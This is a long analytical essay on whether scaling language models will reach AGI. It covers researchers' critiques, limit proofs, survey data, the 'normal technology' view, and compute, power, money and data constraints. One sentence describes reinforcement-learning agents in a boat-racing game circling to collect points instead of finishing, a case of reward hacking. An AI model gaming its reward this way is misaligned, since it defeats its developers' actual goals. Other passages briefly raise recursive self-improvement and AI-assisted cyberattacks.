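In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton argued that language models learn to imitate people by predicting what they would say, whereas an intelligent agent needs to predict what will happen. An agent can correct itself when the result of its action surprises it, but a model that copies text gets no such correction from the world. Sutton also does not regard predicting the next token as a real goal, because the prediction changes nothing outside the model.

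A system that only observes can also learn the wrong lesson. Suppose doctors give a powerful drug only to their sickest patients. A system that studies the records will see that people who take the drug die more often, and may conclude that it is harmful. If the system could choose who received the drug, it would discover that the drug helps. Genewein and colleagues accept that observing others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions.

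Developers can answer that their models no longer only imitate, because reinforcement learning lets them learn from their own attempts. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Sutton and his former student David Silver, gives the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. But this kind of training works best where a program can check the answer, and it normally ends before anyone uses the model, whereas Sutton wants agents that keep learning from whatever happens to them.

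Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, defended imitation differently in his own interview with Patel in October 2025. Animals do not learn everything from experience either. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because it inherits much of that ability through evolution. Karpathy described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution that gives a model a useful starting point it could not realistically reach by trial and error. On this view, a model can start with imitation as long as something else follows.

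### Learning from very little

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, whose work on AlexNet in 2012 helped lead to the age of scaling, says that age ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". His reason is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. In a November 2025 interview he compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and wins contests. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but developers train their models like the first, on huge numbers of problems that resemble the tests.

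François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much it practised. By this definition, high skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. If two systems each solved 90% of a set of puzzles, but one had practised on ten puzzles and the other on ten million, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

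Researchers call this sample efficiency, and driving shows how large the gap can be. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a licence, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Waymo's total includes miles driven while carrying passengers, and the teenager has already spent some 90,000 waking hours learning how objects and people move. Even so, nobody knows how to give a machine the same head start with as little data.

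Inefficient learning may not matter much if it has to happen only once. Waymo can copy what it has learned into every car, whereas each teenager has to learn to drive from scratch. Large language models also pick up some tasks from a few examples in a prompt, and scores on Chollet's tests have risen steeply since he wrote his definition. Inefficiency matters most where there is little data, such as for a disease with forty known patients or a company with its own way of doing things. A system that could not learn from so little data might be superhuman at every common job and still fail at many unusual ones.

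### Learning on the job

The company in that example also needs continual learning. In March, a colleague might tell an AI assistant in an accounts department that one supplier often sends the same invoice twice under different numbers. A human assistant would remember this in April and, after a few similar cases, start to notice other suspicious invoices. An ordinary language model's weights do not change during use, so it loses the lesson when the conversation ends.

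Developers can have the model write itself a note and read it the next day. This works well for facts and explicit rules, but less well for the kind of judgement an experienced accountant could not write down. The notes also accumulate, and the model has to find the right one among thousands. The alternative is to train the weights on each day's work, but storing a new skill this way can damage an old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In Majumdar's theoretical account, training on one task most harms the tasks least like it.

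Karpathy listed continual learning among the missing abilities when he estimated that AGI was about a decade away. He also criticised reinforcement learning for making every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the wrong turns. A model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and receive a single verdict, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. By comparison, 10,000 tokens of ordinary code at GPT-4's loss of 0.91 contain about 13,000 bits that the model did not already predict.

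Karpathy has since become more impressed with current systems. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming by hand in November to leaving about 80% to AI agents in December. That is a large change, but programming has plentiful data and quick feedback, so the change is weak evidence about whether models can learn a job as they do it.

A solution would have effects well beyond the accounts department. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical AI systems can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. A thousand copies working in different offices could each have all the others' experience by the end of the week. Sutskever has similarly described superintelligence as a system that can learn any job but does not need to know them all from the start.

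### Rules and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks for more than two decades. Sarma and colleagues place him at the more sceptical end of those who expect a new approach. Marcus argues that the networks work well on cases similar to their training data but are unreliable on others, because they do not represent abstract rules explicitly. For example, a child who understands long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, but a network that has learned from examples may do well with short numbers and fail with longer ones.

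In a *New York Times* essay in September 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Marcus argued that scaling had failed to deliver AGI. He called for systems with world models, some built-in knowledge and neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with the explicit rules and logic of older AI. His judgement of scaling now looks hasty, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 and its models began to solve open mathematical problems.

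Some of what Marcus asked for has arrived, however. A modern model can multiply two long numbers exactly by writing and running a short program. Marcus counts this as neurosymbolic AI and as support for his position. Someone at OpenAI could equally describe it as a language model that has learned to use a tool. Both descriptions are accurate, so the example doesn't settle who was right.

### Claims of a mathematical limit

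Several papers claim to prove that scaling cannot remove certain limits of language models. One of Majumdar's results is a "reliability ceiling", the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove. Suppose a client could want any of eight colours for a logo, all equally likely, and the instructions rule out all but two. Identifying the right colour takes three bits of information and the instructions supply two, so the ceiling is two-thirds, and no model can exceed it without asking the client a question.

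A human designer with the same instructions faces the same ceiling, because it belongs to the task. Majumdar puts the ceiling at 100% for mathematics and code with complete specifications. A model can raise the ceiling on other tasks by looking up the missing information, if it exists somewhere. The result explains why some tasks will never have a single correct answer, but it doesn't rule out a system far better than people at all the tasks that do.

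Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, take their main argument from the theory of computation. They list every possible model and every possible question, then define the correct answer to each question as something other than what the model at the same position in its list gives. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. They also use Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop, known as the halting problem, to show that any model forced to answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs.

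The argument from the list is valid but weak, because it relies on a definition of truth chosen to make the models fail and doesn't show that they will fail on questions anyone wants to ask. The result about halting concerns real questions, but a model can avoid giving false answers by responding "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues say that their limits hold for every architecture and training method, so the limits would apply equally to LeCun's system or Sutton's, and to people if human thought is computable. Such proofs rule out an infallible machine, but they give no reason to think that scaling will stop short of superintelligence or that a new idea would do better.

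The paper's proof that every model fails infinitely often on a single constructed truth also contains a small mistake. It picks the model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. Picking models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix this, because each model would then be contradicted infinitely often.

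### How many researchers agree

The most cited evidence of wider doubt is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which Barfield (2025) covered in *Startups and academics clash*. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models.

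AAAI (2025) published the results in March, before GPT-5 was released. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. About 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning. If the questions about AGI drew a similar share, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people.

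Academics and company researchers may also disagree partly because different people choose each career. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies investing in them. A survey of mostly company staff would probably be biased the other way, toward optimism.

The survey is better evidence of what researchers thought was missing. Of those who answered the questions about reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which is close to Marcus's view. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel of 24 researchers behind the report named long-term planning, continual learning and episodic memory (the memory of particular events) as shortcomings.

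### What the new companies are building

Several scientists who hold these views have raised large sums to act on them. Transformer gives these details for four companies in 2026:

| Company | Led or founded by | What it is building | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict the effects of actions | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Agents that learn by reinforcement, without human data | Over $1 billion |
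| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | Models that generate interactive worlds | $1 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning, for science | $13.5 million |

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has said little about its methods. Chollet co-founded Ndea, which uses neural networks to guide a search for short programs that explain a few examples.

Silver has the clearest precedent in AlphaZero, which he helped create at DeepMind. It beat the chess program Stockfish after learning entirely from games against itself. But chess has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Ineffable Intelligence will need a substitute for these advantages on tasks that have none of them. A poorly chosen reward can also produce strange behaviour. In OpenAI's early days, agents it trained on a boat-racing game went round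 in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, thinks models that start from human writing may be easier to make safe because they absorb a rough version of human values from it.

World models are already useful for training self-driving cars, but general-purpose ones are at an early stage. Agents can spend only a few minutes in the worlds that Google's Genie 3 generates, and can do little there besides walk and jump. Oliver Cameron, who runs a world-model company called Odyssey, compares today's systems to GPT-2. World models need far more data to improve, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks, and some companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. The world models that LeCun considers the missing piece may therefore need a good deal of scaling too.

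An early result from Unreasonable Labs is hard to interpret. The company says its system proposed a layered lattice, modelled on a butterfly's wing, for a sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary frontier model, and got a similar design that looked passable to them as non-experts. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so neither system necessarily invented anything.

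### When an evolution stops being scaling

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind report broad agreement that the present recipe falls short of AGI, but they class most of the missing pieces as "evolutions" of that recipe, because large groups are already working on them with frontier-scale models. Replacing text pretraining with reinforcement learning, which is roughly Silver's plan, could count as a "paradigm shift". A world model that emerges inside a transformer would be an evolution, but one that engineers build in explicitly might be a paradigm shift.

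This classification depends on how familiar an idea is, which is a poor guide to whether more computation will be enough. A more useful question is what a company would have to do to close a particular gap. If the accounts assistant could learn its job from longer notes and a larger working memory, the company could buy more of what it already has, which would be scaling in the ordinary sense. If the assistant had to update its weights every night without forgetting anything important, someone would first have to find a method that works. No scaling law predicts when that will happen, even if thousands of people are looking and the rest of the system stays the same.

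By this standard, an evolution of the existing method no longer counts as scaling when spending more on that method fails to close the gap. Many of the survey's sceptics and DeepMind's researchers may therefore expect the same future but describe it differently. Both groups would still be right to give wider forecast ranges than someone who thinks computation is the only constraint. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

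The companies scaling most aggressively are also looking for new ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Some people speculate that AI systems will find the missing ideas themselves. In that case, current methods could lead to superintelligence indirectly, even if they aren't sufficient on their own.

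## The view that AI will advance and spread gradually

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI could become far more capable and still take decades to transform the economy. They set out this view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet, whose effects were enormous but came slowly enough for people and institutions to adapt. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects a transformation of cognitive work comparable to earlier transformations of mechanical work, but doubts it will happen within months or years because so many other things have to go right first.

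### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide this process into four stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can go. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Turning a capable model into something useful and reliable |
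| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | The time people need to learn new ways of working |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and institutions |

A method that works in the laboratory can still fail later. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor have studied hospitals' attempts to predict conditions such as sepsis with AI, which often failed in real use. Developers of self-driving cars took much longer than they expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Other delays have little to do with the quality of the technology. In their September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it.

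Automating one part of a job may also achieve little if another part is causing the delay. In competitive fields, people can spend the time they save on outdoing each other. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to file three times as many documents, each side has more to read and their clients may be no better off.

The usual precedent is electricity. Many factory owners first used an electric motor to drive the shafts and belts that a steam engine had driven. The largest gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. The economist Paul Krugman considers this a good example but gives equal weight to two others. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without radical new technologies, and the boom that information technology brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. History therefore supports expecting a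 delay more than it supports any particular forecast of what follows.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think the word "intelligence" combines capability with power, the ability to change one's environment. They say that separating the two rebuts the idea that superintelligence would make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). For example, a system might design a better drug than any chemist could, but people would still control the laboratory, the clinical trials and the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep many such limits outside AI systems, so that a system could not remove them by improving its own design.

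Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with unaided humans, because people have always used tools to extend their abilities, and those tools now include AI. They argue that an AI system should instead be compared with a team of people who also use AI, and they think there are few real-world tasks where the system alone would easily outperform the team. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence uses a different comparison, with human experts limited to the technology of 2010. A system could therefore meet that definition without being much better than today's experts using that same system.

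The argument depends on people continuing to add something to what AI can do alone. In chess they no longer do, and a grandmaster who overrules the best program will usually make its play worse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has far surpassed people at chess, where huge amounts of computation give it a decisive advantage, but they don't expect the same in forecasting elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, replies that there is no reason evolution would have given humans the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trained teams with fairly simple tools can already forecast almost as well as the available information allows. If Alexander is right about forecasting, and if business strategy and scientific research turn out to be similar, people using AI would gradually come to do no better than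 AI alone, and they would work more slowly.

### Why a breakthrough would not refute it

LeCun, Sutton and others say AI needs new methods, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what happens after a method works. They could accept that scaling alone will give models every ability on the sceptics' list and still expect the economy to change slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have become more optimistic about scaling. A June 2024 essay, which they list among their main essays in *At a glance*, was subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also announce STABL, a non-profit they are founding to study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects. If clinical trials are the slow part of curing a disease, for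 instance, they want to know whether anyone can make trials faster without making them less safe.

Narayanan grants AI so much capability that some readers question whether he should call it "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which he seems to expect chief executives to leave most or all of their big decisions to AI.

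Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025. They had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving, so they did not think one weak release supported their view or that a breakthrough would count against it. Their position is consistent, but it is hard to test against progress in AI. They admit that many readers find their central claim, that AI affects society only through a long chain of causes, almost tautological. Their estimate that the chain takes decades is the part that could turn out to be wrong.

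### When more capability is not worth its cost

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), gives a different reason to expect gradual progress. When Boeing was developing the 747 in the mid-1960s, aircraft had been getting faster for years. Many people expected this to continue, and Boeing was mainly interested in a supersonic airliner. About sixty years later, airliners still largely resemble the 747. Engineers could make them faster, but halving transatlantic flight times was not worth the extra cost and noise.

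Raffel thinks language models could follow the same path. He cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the cost of training a model rises about fivefold each year, and leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. At that rate, those costs would reach $250 billion in two years. Epoch also estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every eight months. If the price of computation stayed the same, an ability that costs $10 billion to produce now would cost about $1.25 billion in two years. Many customers might prefer to wait for today's abilities to become cheap.

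Raffel suspects that some tasks have already reached this point. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, a frontier model, to fix a small fault in an app's interface, it built an elaborate system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better. Similarly, someone who wants a taco recipe doesn't need a model that can solve open math problems.

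But a few buyers could fund frontier models if they valued them enough, even if ordinary customers wouldn't pay for them. Air forces bought supersonic fighters even though airlines had little use for supersonic planes, and a drug company or an army might pay for AI abilities that most people would never notice. A better AI model might also help its developer build the next one, whereas a faster airliner did little to help Boeing design its successor. Raffel's argument is a good reason to expect customers in some markets to settle for cheaper models, but a weaker reason to expect every lab to stop building more capable ones.

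### What adoption and productivity data show so far

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys American firms about their use of AI. In answer to the same question, about 18% said they were using it in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031, but new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. The share is also a poor measure of how heavily firms use AI, because a firm where one employee uses a chatbot and a firm that has reorganised around AI can both answer yes.

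Large companies have moved faster. In its survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect on earnings, slightly fewer than the 39% the year before. The two figures cover different groups, so they don't show how many of the companies scaling up agents had benefited, but they suggest that wider use has not yet made financial benefits more common. The earnings figures also rely on respondents' own estimates, and it is hard to work out how much of a company's profit came from AI.

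Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose research MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% and software releases by 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. With gains of this size, a team would do more than twice as much coding per release as before. This may be partly because people still have to decide what to build, check the code and fix what goes wrong. Some of the extra code may also lead to releases later.

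The weak effect on downloads raises the question of demand, since more apps add little to the economy if few people have a use for them. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) argues that economists usually study how AI could raise productivity and seldom ask what people will want from it.

Even large productivity gains may be confined to part of the economy. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a Korea Times op-ed by an Oxford academic, argues that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20% of the US and UK economies, total output would rise by "only 20 percent". The arithmetic is right, but whether that is a small gain depends on how long it takes. Over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the current US rate of about 2%. Over forty years, it would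 add less than half a point.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which changes what they do with it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but had apparently only reached 200 million a year later. Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning rose dramatically. This supports their point about the gap between models and products, though here a simple product change removed a barrier almost at once.

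### Who can avoid the slow stages

AI labs can use a new model before anyone else has bought it, so a hospital's slow adoption doesn't delay a lab that uses AI to write code and run experiments. If this helps the lab build a better model, capabilities could accelerate while most firms have barely changed. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that developers may soon build a system that can develop its own successor.

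Narayanan and Kapoor originally argued that a system cannot overcome the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI by improving its own technical design. This may be true of obstacles such as drug trials and labour laws, but it is less convincing for a lab's own research, where the obstacles are mostly computing power, the time experiments take and the difficulty of the science. In his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He still doesn't expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and say that expert reviewers rejected the first papers the agents produced.

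The gradual view could therefore be right about the economy and still have no bearing on whether a lab builds superintelligence, because DeepMind's definition doesn't require anyone outside the lab to use the system. To deny that such a system would be a superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their argument about people using AI, not on the pace of adoption.

Attackers can also avoid the slow stages. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's network even if the hospital has not adopted AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) largely agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

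Narayanan and Kapoor's case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. Automated programs have been better than humans at finding certain software flaws for years, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems and could run the programs on them. Biological attacks also require materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can make harder to obtain. But defenders still have to adopt the tools and repair the flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Slow diffusion makes this worse, because an attacker needs only one working tool while thousands of organisations need to improve their defences. An attacker may not need a frontier model either. Raffel mentions a recent AI worm, a program that spreads between computers, that apparently combined a mediocre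 model with sophisticated surrounding software.

### What would count against the gradual view

Current economic figures do little to show whether the gradual view or one of its rivals is correct. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, Thompson observes that US growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research in 2028 would also expect similar figures in 2026.

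Economic growth could eventually provide a clearer test of the gradual view. The Bennett School of Public Policy compares three scenarios from Anthropic, in which the economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. At these rates it would double in about 29, 13 or 5 years. The spread of broadband helped take US growth to around 5% in the late 1990s, so growth in the middle scenario would be only slightly faster than it was when an earlier normal technology spread. The fastest scenario, which also has 12% unemployment, would be very hard to reconcile with the view that AI will change the economy over decades.

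Sarma and colleagues suggest earlier signs that should make people reconsider long timelines, including AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the software projects as another gain in capability. Automated AI research would be a more serious challenge to their view, since they say they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

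They have also made testable predictions. They doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If AI clearly outperformed them at both, that would weaken their claim that few tasks resemble chess, though winning debates alone would not settle the prediction about self-interest.

The most direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would measure how long the world takes to change after AI acquires an ability. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. If hospitals, law firms and software companies then changed within months, without the long reorganisation that electricity required, the barriers to adoption would be much weaker than they think.

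## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing

Under the scaling-law formula, halving the loss that training can still remove takes about a hundred times as much computation. Scaling can therefore continue only if chips, electricity, money, and the data or experience that models learn from all grow exponentially. Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of these inputs, as long as researchers keep finding improvements.

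### Chips and training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. No public estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the labs can check whether the trend has held.

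Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* considered four possible limits: power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the unavoidable delays in training computations). It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A lab would reach that scale in spring 2029 if its training compute grew fivefold a year, or in late 2029 at the fourfold rate the study assumed.

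The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate for the computing power used in training runs. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while because each uses only a small share of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put that share at about 2.5% of installed capacity in September 2025. If it doubled every year, it would reach 25% in early 2029. A single run would then leave fewer chips for the lab's own customers and experiments, and for every other lab.

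Labs have also increased training compute by training for longer. Training runs have lengthened by about 40% a year, which accounts for around a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027 and then stop lengthening, because a lab that needed more time would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. After that, labs will have to get all further growth from better chips or more of them.

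The leading labs can still take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of working AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI had quadrupled its computing power in each of the previous two years, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If the two companies started at 20% and kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's total kept tripling, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. They could then grow no faster than the industry, and to keep quadrupling, they would need the world to more than double its spending on AI computing every year.

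Chip factories may not be able to raise output quickly. In 2025 the bottlenecks in making AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Data centres also take time to build. xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, but a site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years.

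This may already be affecting the largest sites. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds it, with the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. At that rate, the record would reach 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects the largest site by then, Meta's Hyperion, to have 3.7 million. A new gigawatt site started now would not be ready by that date, though a lab could link several sites for one training run.

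### Electricity

OpenAI's data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The largest single site in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, more than San Diego's average demand. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin in 2028. The figures for individual sites come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. They are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

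In April 2025 Epoch AI extrapolated that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. Companies would probably find the chips and the capital but might run short of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Nine gigawatts is three to four times the capacity Microsoft plans for Wisconsin, and few places could supply it. Splitting a training run among several sites would ease the problem.

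The world has enough electricity overall, since Epoch AI's projections for AI data centres in 2030 range from 1.2% to a little over 2% of global demand. Grid connections are harder to get. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power plant that opened in 2023 had applied to join the grid nearly five years earlier. That wait also affects new data centres, which need new generators unless they install their own gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis. Large users also face stricter terms. In November 2025 Virginia's regulator approved a rate class that requires them to pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they contract for, according to Quartz (2026). Power shortages are therefore likely to delay particular sites well before 2030, even if they don't limit the industry as a whole until about then.

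### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Not all of this is for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

Analysts expect the largest data-centre operators to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). Spending could grow much more slowly than in 2026, but analysts have been far too cautious so far and have raised their 2027 estimates by an average of 183%. The companies are also starting to spend more than they earn. Bank of America estimates that they could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's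 *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

Continued funding from lenders and shareholders depends largely on AI revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The total is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. If revenue kept tripling every year, You and Bye calculate, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either growth will slow before then or AI will transform the economy.

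Anthropic's spending commitments depend heavily on further growth. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, then rose 47% in the third, to $16.96 billion. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, almost all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Those commitments are about 13 times its annualised revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that the company could struggle to meet them if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation.

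Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, which gives a base for estimating what further scaling would cost. Epoch AI takes this figure to cover all of Anthropic's research computing, not just one final training run.

| | 2025 level | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly training cost | $4.1 billion | $41 billion | $410 billion |
| Compared with the four companies' 2026 capital spending (about $730 billion) | 0.6% | 6% | 56% |
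| Compared with Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue (about $68 billion) | 6% | 60% | 600% |

Training costs have been rising about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the tenfold increase arrives in 2027 and the hundredfold increase in 2029. Anthropic could afford the tenfold increase if its revenue keeps growing. The hundredfold increase would need revenue of many hundreds of billions of dollars. If five labs each spent that much, the total would be about $2 trillion a year, nearly three times what the four companies will spend on everything in 2026. But chip performance per dollar grows about 1.49-fold a year, so 100 times the spending in 2029 would buy over 400 times the computation.

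### The data wall

A model trained with more computation also needs more data, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the public internet holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to run out of new text, a limit known as the data wall, between 2026 and 2032.

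Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Training sets have been growing about 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate the largest would reach 300 trillion tokens in mid-2027. The low estimate of the stock would have put the date in spring 2026, and the high estimate would put it in autumn 2028. Developers can delay the shortage by training on images, video and private documents. They can also use synthetic data, which is training data written by models.

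Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed how training on model-generated text can go wrong in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. Each generation got worse, and the last ones wrote nonsense. The main cause is that rare things disappear. Suppose one sentence in a hundred mentions a certain disease. A sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If that happens, a model that learns only from that sample will never mention the disease, and neither will its successors.

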